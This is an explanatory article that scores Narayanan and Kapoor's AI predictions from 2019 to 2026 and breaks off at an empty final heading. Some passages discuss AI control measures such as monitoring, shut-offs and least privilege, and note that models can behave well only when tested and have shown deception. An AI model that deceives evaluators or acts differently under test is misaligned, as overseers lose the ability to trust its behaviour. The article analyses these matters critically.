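# Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on AI, 2019 to 2025: how their views changed and how their predictions fared

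## What did Narayanan call AI snake oil in 2019, and has that claim held?

Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor is his former doctoral student. They are among the most cited critics of inflated claims about AI and of predictions that AI will end in catastrophe. Their joint work grew out of a talk Narayanan gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 2019. A paper on predictive algorithms followed in 2023, the book *AI Snake Oil* in 2024 and the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025.

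Many of their claims can be checked, and each one scored here gets one of five verdicts. A claim has *held* if later evidence supports it and *failed* if later evidence contradicts it. It is *mixed* if part of it held and part failed, or if good evidence points both ways. *Untested* means the evidence weighed doesn't settle whether the claim is right. *Too vague to score* means the wording doesn't make clear what would count as right or wrong. Each verdict applies to the claim as its author worded it at the time and is dated to the latest evidence used.

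### The talk and its three groups of tasks

In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan applied the term to AI products that do not and cannot work as advertised, after the fake remedies of travelling salesmen. His first example was software on sale to employers, which he called "an elaborate random number generator". It rated job applicants' personality and suitability from a 30-second video, using their body language and speech patterns but not what they said.

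Narayanan was relying on common sense when he criticized the video software in 2019. In a later talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, he described an investigative journalist's subsequent test of such software. The journalist uploaded altered copies of a video, one with a bookshelf in the background, and got radically different scores. This was one journalist's trial, as reported by Narayanan, but the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool measures personality.

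He suggested that employers bought such products because "AI" is an umbrella term. Some of the technologies it covers had made real progress, and sellers of the rest used that progress to promote their own products. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, has nothing in common with a tool that claims to predict job performance. The talk therefore sorted existing applications by how accurate they could become, apart from an aside on how far off general AI might be.

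Narayanan rated AI highest on perception tasks, such as face recognition, speech-to text, diagnosis from medical scans and song identification, along with the related task of making deepfakes. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, and a system with enough data and computing power will learn the patterns that separate the two cases. He worried about face recognition because it worked so well.

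Automating judgment covers spam filtering, essay grading, content recommendation and the detection of hate speech or copyrighted material. The machine learns these tasks from examples of human decisions. Because reasonable people disagree about some of those decisions, Narayanan expected the systems to improve but never to become perfect. He thought policy should address their errors, for instance by giving people a way to appeal when a filter wrongly removes their post.

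Narayanan called the group of applications that predict social outcomes "fundamentally dubious". It includes predictive policing and forecasts of who will reoffend, who will do well in a job, which children are at risk and who might commit terrorism. These predictions are difficult because the system has to give an answer before the outcome has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor later used the term "predictive AI" for systems that forecast a person's future so that someone can make a decision about them.

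### The evidence in the talk

Narayanan relied most heavily on the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition organised by the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik and others. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the results, and Narayanan was one of its many co-authors. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. In total, 457 researchers applied to take part and 160 teams made valid submissions.

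The organisers reported accuracy as R², which compares a model's errors with those of a very lazy guesser:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the training average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Narayanan told his audience that most people would intuitively expect a score between 0.5 and 0.8. The best submissions scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for the child's school grades, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for both eviction and a caregiver's job training, and 0.03 for a caregiver's layoff.

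A regression with four variables did almost as well as the best submissions and beat many of the others. Three of the variables described the mother at the birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or a close proxy, measured when the child was nine. The submissions' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so a better technique of the same kind is unlikely to have done much better. Salganik and colleagues cautioned that they had studied only one dataset and six outcomes, and that predictability probably varies with the outcome and how far ahead it is predicted.

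Narayanan's other example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, had compared it with a formula that used two features, age and number of prior offences. In Narayanan's figures, COMPAS was right 65% of the time using 137 features, and the two-feature formula was right 67% of the time. He added that the data record rearrest, not reoffending, so even some of this accuracy may come from predicting police behaviour.

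equivant, the maker of COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items are not inputs to the risk model and that the study had no independent validation sample. If the first point is right, the study compared a short formula with a somewhat longer one, which makes it weaker evidence about complex AI but does not make COMPAS any more accurate.

Narayanan concluded from these cases that AI forecasts of how people's lives will go are "not substantially better than manual scoring using just a few features", which he labelled his key claim. He called the claim falsifiable and promised to change his mind or add caveats if contrary evidence appeared. On his closing slide he restated it in a milder form, that manual scoring rules are just as accurate "in most cases", and in a much bolder one, that AI "can't predict social outcomes".

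### What the two authors built on it

Narayanan put the slides online on 19 November 2019. *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project* reports tens of thousands of downloads. Kapoor became involved a year later, when he took a course on the limits to prediction that Narayanan and Salganik taught, according to *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book*.

Their main scholarly work on the subject is *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023). The paper uses "predictive optimization" to mean automated decisions about people that rest on machine predictions of their future. In *AI cannot predict the future*, a newsletter post about the project, the team describes reading 387 news articles, competition descriptions and reports, and finding 47 real applications. They picked the eight most consequential, including tools that predict pre-trial risk, child maltreatment and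 school dropout, and checked each against seven criticisms from the research literature. They concluded that any such tool is illegitimate by default unless its developer can justify how it avoids these flaws. This goes well beyond the 2019 claim because it puts the burden of proof on developers, and accuracy figures alone cannot settle whether it belongs there.

The two also point to a failure in medicine. Epic, whose records software serves 54% of patients in the United States, offers a tool that estimates every 20 minutes a hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such tools are usually scored by how often they rank a random patient who gets sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would score 50%. Epic reported scores of 76% to 83%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports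 that researchers who checked close to 40,000 hospitalizations found a score of 63%.

The cause was Epic's definition of the target, which dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to recognise patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, and it lost much of its apparent accuracy when the researchers excluded scores from after the intervention. A follow-up described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) found that the tool could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

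This serious failure of a widely installed product fits the label of snake oil, but it is poor evidence for the key claim. Sepsis is not a social outcome, and according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the tool was a penalized logistic regression, which is itself a fairly simple model.

### Later tests of the key claim

A proper test compares a complex model with a simple one on the same people. The broadest so far, from October 2026, is *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…* by Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues. They returned to the Fragile Families data with 484 outcomes instead of six and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. The median gain over a regression on a single feature was 0.01, and for 31% of outcomes the single-feature regression did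 better.

Even where prediction worked, complex models did little better than simple ones. For household income, a complex model reached an R² of 0.53, and a model with one feature matched it. For the child's height at 15, a complex model reached 0.62, against 0.33 for a regression on sex alone. When the researchers added height at age nine to the regression, it matched the complex model with only two features.

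One could object to this result that the sample was small, at 2,121 families, and that the methods were standard and included no language models. The Dutch fertility challenge PreFer partly answers both objections. In the challenge, described in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), entrants were asked to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part of the contest used a survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and the other used government registers covering nearly six million.

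On the register data, the best model reached an R² of 0.35, compared with 0.15 for a logistic regression on six basic predictors such as age, partnership and existing children. On the survey data, the best model reached 0.53, compared with 0.38 for a regression that used only people's stated plans to have children.

These gains are real and far above the median gain of 0.01 in the 2026 Fragile Families study. They look even larger on the PreFer paper's headline measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. On the registers, F1 rose from 0.19 to 0.59. But the baselines used a fixed cut-off of 50% for predicting a birth, while several teams tuned theirs to raise the score. R² is the fairer comparison because it does not depend on a cut-off.

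More data and newer methods helped less than one might expect. The winning register model gained little from training on more than about 100,000 of the roughly four million records. It used decision trees on roughly 100 variables, most of them from a file the organisers prepared. Two teams tried newer approaches that many people hoped would do better, and both finished just behind, with F1 scores of 0.57.

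One of these approaches follows life2vec, a model that represents a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model represents a sentence. According to *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), its developers trained it on registry data for six million Danes and found predictive signal about mortality and other outcomes. In PreFer, a similar model did not beat the decision trees. The other team fine-tuned a language model on written life histories and reported that most of its performance came from a decision-tree prediction inserted into the text. That model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, is small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about what current language models could do.

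The strongest evidence against Narayanan comes from Liu and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on the histories of about 65,000 people in a German panel study, then had it predict the next event in a person's life and the age at which it would happen. The model got both right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, and 8.6% for logistic regression. The results were much closer for the type of event alone, at 61.6%, 58.2% and 52.9% respectively.

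So most of the advantage lies in timing. Some of the events are also close to automatic, such as leaving military service after entering it. And the models predict what comes next, while a court or an employer asks whether a particular thing will happen to a particular person. None of the baselines was a hand-made score of a few features, so the study does not test the claim as worded. But it does show that language models can find information in life histories that the older methods missed.

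The evidence has changed less in criminal justice, the field of the COMPAS comparison. The review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* (2022) found that logistic regression and more complex models predict recidivism about equally well. It also found a typical accuracy of 81%, well above the COMPAS figure, though across different populations and definitions of reoffending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor co-authored with others, cites further studies in which a single variable or district-level information does about as well as complex prediction.

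### The verdicts

The key claim has **held**, on evidence up to October 2026. Births are an exception, because going from 0.15 to 0.35 is a substantial improvement on any ordinary reading, and Narayanan should add the caveat he promised. But his closing slide limited the claim to "most cases", and the median gain across 484 other outcomes was 0.01, so one exception does not overturn it. The evidence should be treated with some caution because it comes largely from Narayanan and Kapoor's own circle. Salganik co-wrote both the 2026 Fragile Families study and the PreFer paper, and Kapoor also co-wrote the PreFer paper. PreFer was an open contest, though, and its entrants had a strong incentive to beat the baseline.

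The bolder claim that AI "can't predict social outcomes" is **too vague to score**, since Narayanan never said how accurate a forecast must be to count as a prediction. If "can't" means that randomness makes accurate prediction impossible, the evidence so far does not show this. Sivak and colleagues simulated the randomness of conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure, and estimated that a model with perfect knowledge of everything else could reach an F1 score of at least 0.88 on the registers. The best entrant reached 0.59. Other kinds of chance surely lower that ceiling, but the researchers could not say by how much.

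In the talk's one forecast of improvement, Narayanan was "comfortable predicting" that face recognition would continue to get much more accurate. One could check this by comparing the error rates of leading systems in 2019 and 2026 on the same kind of photographs, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs such tests. None of the studies discussed above measures this, so the verdict is **untested**.

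## How did their position change from snake oil to normal technology?

In 2019 Narayanan warned buyers about AI products that do not work. By 2025 he and Kapoor argued that even AI that works very well would take decades to change society. Most of this change came from taking up a new subject, and they have not withdrawn their earlier claims about predictive AI. They have admitted few errors, and the clearest admissions concern wording. But their statements on general AI and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI, have changed more than they have acknowledged.

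### ChatGPT and the book

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. About a week later, Narayanan and Kapoor called it a bullshit generator in their newsletter, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech intended to persuade without regard for the truth. A language model learns to produce plausible text, and nothing in its training marks which statements are true.

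They also thought it could be very useful for certain tasks. A programmer who asks for help with debugging can easily check the answer, and in fiction the truth does not matter. Translation works because the training text contains many pages in more than one language, which give the model correct translations to learn from. The 2019 talk had mentioned generative AI only in connection with deepfakes, so the post extended their views to a new subject without retracting anything.

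They were more doubtful about how far chatbots would spread. They wrote that even a 10% failure rate is too high for many applications, and that it was "far from obvious" that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life for learning, search or conversation. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, according to a survey they cited in 2025. They used the survey to show how shallow adoption was, since this use amounted to 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and did not revisit their earlier doubt.

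In *AI Snake Oil*, published in September 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged each kind of AI separately. They argued that predictive AI mostly fails and probably always will, for the reasons Narayanan had given in 2019. They thought generative AI had made real progress, but that its products were immature, unreliable and easy to misuse. Around the same time, they used the newsletter to discuss the larger questions of the 2025 essay. In July 2024 they argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, and in August they welcomed a shift by AI companies "from creating gods to building products".

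### The argument of the 2025 essay

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal and still have major effects. They rejected the view of AI as something like a separate species that may soon become superintelligent. They meant "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

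Narayanan and Kapoor start their argument by dividing progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. The cost of computing and researchers' tendency to work on the same ideas slow it down, but Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if invention sped up without limit. Product development, which they called innovation, turns a method into something people can use, and the obstacle at this stage is reliability. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned from their own driving, but their improvement took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of trials only as far as safety allowed.

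Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and it depends on how fast people change their working habits. Diffusion is the wider social process, which may require new kinds of organisation, new norms and laws.

Their main example is the electrification of factories, which Narayanan described again in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). A steam-powered factory had one massive engine that drove the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power and gained little. The benefits came when they realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it, and rearranged the whole factory around the production line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers. All this took about 40 years.

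One of the main points in dispute is how well the example carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. But AI may be able to help with the reorganisation that its own use requires, whereas an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory.

Some of their other evidence for slow diffusion is weaker. They pointed out that most of the predictive AI applications from their 2023 paper still use decades-old statistics, mainly regression, and attributed this largely to safety. But if complex models barely outperform simple ones at predicting people's lives, as Narayanan claimed in 2019, agencies have little reason to switch, and the fact that they haven't is weak evidence of how fast AI spreads when it works. They also blamed the failure of Epic's sepsis tool on the difficulty of catching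 errors in complex models, although that tool was a form of logistic regression.

In the second part of their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power instead of intelligence, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. They count AI among those tools, so they compare AI acting alone with people using AI. They expected AI alone to have little advantage over people using it in most real tasks, and named political forecasting and persuasion as tests.

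They then described the feared loss of control as happening in two steps: growing capability gives AI systems power, and powerful systems escape control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be prevented, so they try to align AI, making sure that even a very powerful system pursues the same goals as people. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent the first step by limiting what capable systems are allowed to do. Narayanan said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that power belongs both to the AI system and to its environment, "and that environment is something that we control" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025).

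The essay lists ways to control AI without having a person approve every action, including audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the security rule that a program should get only the access its task needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expected businesses to want such controls, since poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes, with regulation to back them up. They acknowledged that this had not worked for social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product.

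They applied the same reasoning to the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do so. They argued that a system that took orders so literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. However, a system might behave well in tests only because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that leading models had already shown some deception, but called it "a mere engineering problem". Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to detect deception. This answer to deception is the weakest step in the argument, because success in small jobs is little reason to trust a system that can recognise a test.

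They called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compared it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation will not reveal whether a war is coming.

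In their policy section, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rejected nonproliferation, which means limiting who may have powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on models that anyone can download. They argued that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and that the cost of building them keeps falling. They also argued that limits would leave society dependent on a few companies, so that one flaw could affect every product built on the same model.

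Narayanan and Kapoor favoured resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Many of their proposals, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for defenders against cyberattacks, would be useful on almost any view of AI. They acknowledged that others, such as promoting competition and openly released models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advised governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. This part of their advice depends on their forecast being right. The essay leaves out military AI, which they said needed a separate analysis.

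### What they conceded in September 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the essay became the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed the newsletter after it and announced a book for 2027. They said the new name reflected a shift in focus from AI's present and near-term effects to its medium-term future, which supports reading the move from snake oil to normal technology as a change of subject.

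They also made their plainest concessions in the guide, clarifying their position without withdrawing any predictions. They wrote that they "could have been more explicit" that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. Chatbots had already had social effects that surprised most observers, including the popularity of AI companions and cases of so-called AI psychosis. They also wrote that they "should have been clearer" that resilience matters for diffuse harms like these as well as for catastrophes. They thought "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but feared it would not convey their disagreement with people who see AI as an exception to history.

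Their September restatement also changed the thesis. In April they offered predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like normal technology. In September they wrote that the core of the thesis was a causal framework, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have". In this framework, AI affects society when people deploy it, and the long path from capability to impact gives people many chances to intervene. They said that anyone who accepts this subscribes to the thesis. They added that many readers found it "almost tautological", and that they themselves regarded it as "a very weak claim".

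### Recursive self-improvement and general AI in 2026

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that AI that learned to improve itself might speed up invention without limit, but that their framework would still hold because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system. Narayanan qualified this in his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026. He said that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of how one might come about.

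He spent much of the keynote arguing that the exception was unlikely to matter soon. He said "recursive self-improvement" could mean either a system that automatically tests small changes to its own design, which researchers have had in some form for years, or one that replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community. Even a real breakthrough would not automatically produce humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence, which he treated as separate developments. New medical treatments, for example, would still have to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. He said he took self-improvement seriously but was not very worried about it.

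His position on general AI has moved further. In the 2019 talk, he said in an aside that experts put artificial general intelligence about 50 years away, and suggested that even this might be too optimistic. In *What will be left for us to work on?* he discussed the claim that it is already here and agreed with one interpretation of it. He said that today's models already have the potential to transform the economy, and that even without better models, people would gradually remove the remaining obstacles over a couple of decades. He presented this, accurately, as a restatement of the 2025 argument, but its tone is very different from that of the 2019 talk.

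It is not a complete reversal, because Narayanan still sees "a very long way to go" before AI is humanlike, especially in creativity. On evidence up to July 2026, the 2019 aside is **too vague to score**, because he did not define general AI precisely enough. The aside was badly wrong if he meant AI capable enough to eventually transform the economy, which he now thinks exists. He still thinks general AI is far off if it means AI with the full range of human abilities.

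By the autumn the argument had reached a wide audience. On 9 October Narayanan appeared on The Ezra Klein Show in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode named after the essay's central distinction. The programme's description contrasts the view of AI as an "alien mind" with the view that it is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for their history to serve as a guide.

A month later Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They placed it on a chart with two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between capability and social change. On this chart, many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics are high on the first axis and low on the second, while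 defenders of existing institutions are the reverse. The founders wanted STABL to be high on both.

In the announcement, Narayanan and Kapoor ask much more of institutions than they did in the 2025 essay. In 2025 they wrote that keeping AI under control would not require drastic policy interventions. In 2026 they and Bommasani wrote that adapting to advanced AI would take "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, since a society can control a technology and still need to reorganise itself to benefit from it, but the emphasis is new. In their 2023 paper, they had urged institutions to reject predictive tools unless developers could justify them. The founders of STABL criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of excessive caution.

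### Objections

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the essay in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025). He is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. He argued that people were already adopting AI quickly, even in high-stakes professions, and that AI able to improve itself would not be bound by the speed limits the essay describes.

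On self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model still has to pass through trials, laws and organisations that it does not control. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a laboratory breakthrough to transform the economy overnight. It is less convincing over several years, because people can change those institutions. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about medicine. They treat the slowness of clinical trials as the start of the analysis and ask whether drug testing could become faster. If it could, the history of technology is a weaker guide to how long the change will take.

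Another objection is that the thesis rules out too little to be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe it as a very weak claim, and their essay mixes prediction with prescription. If firms hand important decisions to AI with little oversight, one could say either that the prediction of human control failed or that people ignored good advice. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they meant the claim to be weak. In their view, if most people already accept the framework, they should also accept its implication and worry less about the speed of invention and more about deployment.

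That defence works for a framework but not for a forecast. On evidence up to November 2026, the core thesis as restated in September 2025 is **too vague to score**, because almost any pace of change would fit a long causal chain with many points of leverage. The condition Narayanan added in 2026 makes the thesis even harder to refute, since he could attribute a sudden transformation to the discontinuity he had exempted. The April 2025 essay is easier to test because it gives a timescale of decades and makes specific predictions about forecasting, adoption and work, which can be scored one by one.

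The education writer Audrey Watters attacks the thesis from the opposite side to Alexander. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal". She does not believe that AI now works as advertised, and wonders whether society has grown used to the deception. She concedes that this reading may be ungenerous. But Narayanan and Kapoor had applied "snake oil" only to certain products, never to AI as a whole. They also do not use "normal" to mean harmless, since their essay lists inequality, mass surveillance and worsening labour conditions among the likely results of normal AI.

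Watters's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that calling AI normal makes it the latest step in an inevitable march of progress, and so hides the interests of the companies and governments that direct it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers serve the interests of owners and the state while presenting themselves as neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that technology determines its own course, and in his keynote Narayanan urged his audience not to accept a future of AI-run companies as inevitable. But they expect capable AI to keep improving and spreading, and they want institutions to change to make good use of it, whereas Watters thinks people can refuse it.

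## Which of their predictions about what AI can do have held?

The 2025 essay depends partly on the claim that chance limits how well anyone can perform in many fields and that skilled people are already close to that limit, which would leave even a very capable AI little room to do better. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore chose political forecasting and persuasion as tests.

### Forecasting

In the April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They meant especially teams of people with simple automated tools. They set no end date and did not say how big a lead would count as meaningful.

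Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04 on that question, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so lower is better. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, now converts this score into a Brier Index, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

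ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at forecasting. Its questions concern events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. In spring 2026 the superforecasters were still ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that they led 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result.

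By July the superforecasters had lost their lead. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported this in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the entry by the firm Cassi AI (p = 0.41) or two entries by xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15), and it judged that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

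ForecastBench is an imperfect test of the prediction. According to Epoch AI, a program generates many of its questions from databases such as Yahoo Finance, so some are about share prices rather than geopolitical events. On the questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters are given the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than that price and that none reliably beat it. A model can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the price set by human traders.

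The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor described, because it sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, when the essay was new, the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were more skilled (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

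Some forecasters have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that he now thinks language models are close to competing with the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they could not. He notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August 2026, but that tournament ranks individuals, so it is weaker evidence about how AI compares with teams of experts.

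The prediction has **held**, on evidence up to 1 December 2026. AI has matched expert teams but not passed them. However, it caught up in little more than a year, and the next few seasons will be a much harder test. If the bots stop improving near the human level, that will support the idea of a ceiling, but if they open a clear lead, both the prediction and the reasoning behind it will have failed.

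### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Most experiments on AI persuasion don't test this, because they measure whether people change an opinion, which requires no sacrifice. In the essay, the pair criticise one set of safety tests for this reason. In some of the tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI. In others, they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, which would cost them money, but many people give to charity without being manipulated.

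An experiment in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025) comes closer. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a chat partner, either a person or a language model, tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The language model was better at steering people in both directions, and the people it misled earned less. But their losses were small, they believed they were acting in their own interest, and the human persuaders were paid volunteers without special training.

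The prediction is **untested**. A proper test would compare how well AI and professional persuaders, such as experienced salespeople, can get people to do something they know is against their own interests. Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically.

### Benchmarks and software engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in the essay that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, overstate how useful AI is. The easier a task is to score automatically, the less it resembles professional work. A model can pass a bar exam without being able to practise law. They wrote that in software engineering, AI excelled at self-contained problems, while its real-world impact was hard to measure "but appears to be modest".

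The best-known measure of progress on such tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log h − log t)

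Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, p is 50%, so a model with a ten-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours. This doesn't mean the model works alone for ten hours, since it usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

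The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original paper. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 had been much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. That is a reason to discount some of the early growth, but not the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already above 30 minutes.

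METR warns against reading its time horizon as a measure of useful work. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the people it times are new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

The November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the result, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

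Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time on METR's scale with the length it completes at that rate in real work at OpenAI and Google. The METR-based figures were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam estimated those figures from another index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but the estimation method is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

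Narayanan's group at Princeton has tried to explain the gap by measuring reliability separately from capability. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A business can use the first kind by giving it only the tasks it can do, but can hardly automate anything with the second. The benchmarks his group examined did not distinguish between these two kinds of agent.

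The researchers used 10 to 12 measures of reliability, grouped under four headings: whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes in its surroundings, detects its own failures, and fails in ways that people can repair. They used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose dramatically, but Narayanan reported in *What will be left for us to work on?* that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

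METR's results give some support to the distinction. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. But the Princeton study doesn't cover the models of autumn 2026, and its researcher has a public position to defend, so an outside group should repeat it on newer models.

Their claim that benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness has **held**, on evidence up to November 2026. Their claim that AI had a "modest" effect on software engineering also **held**, as a description of spring 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025. If AI had little effect at a company that builds coding tools, it probably had even less elsewhere.

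That description is now out of date, at least at the AI companies. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

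In his keynote, Narayanan gave a reason to expect smaller gains. He estimated that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work, and said AI was not speeding up the rest. If AI made that third instantaneous, engineers would be at most 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as productive. Either Anthropic's staff greatly overestimate their gains or AI is speeding up more of the work than he allows. Staff surveys are poor evidence for deciding which is true. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

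### The posts on scaling

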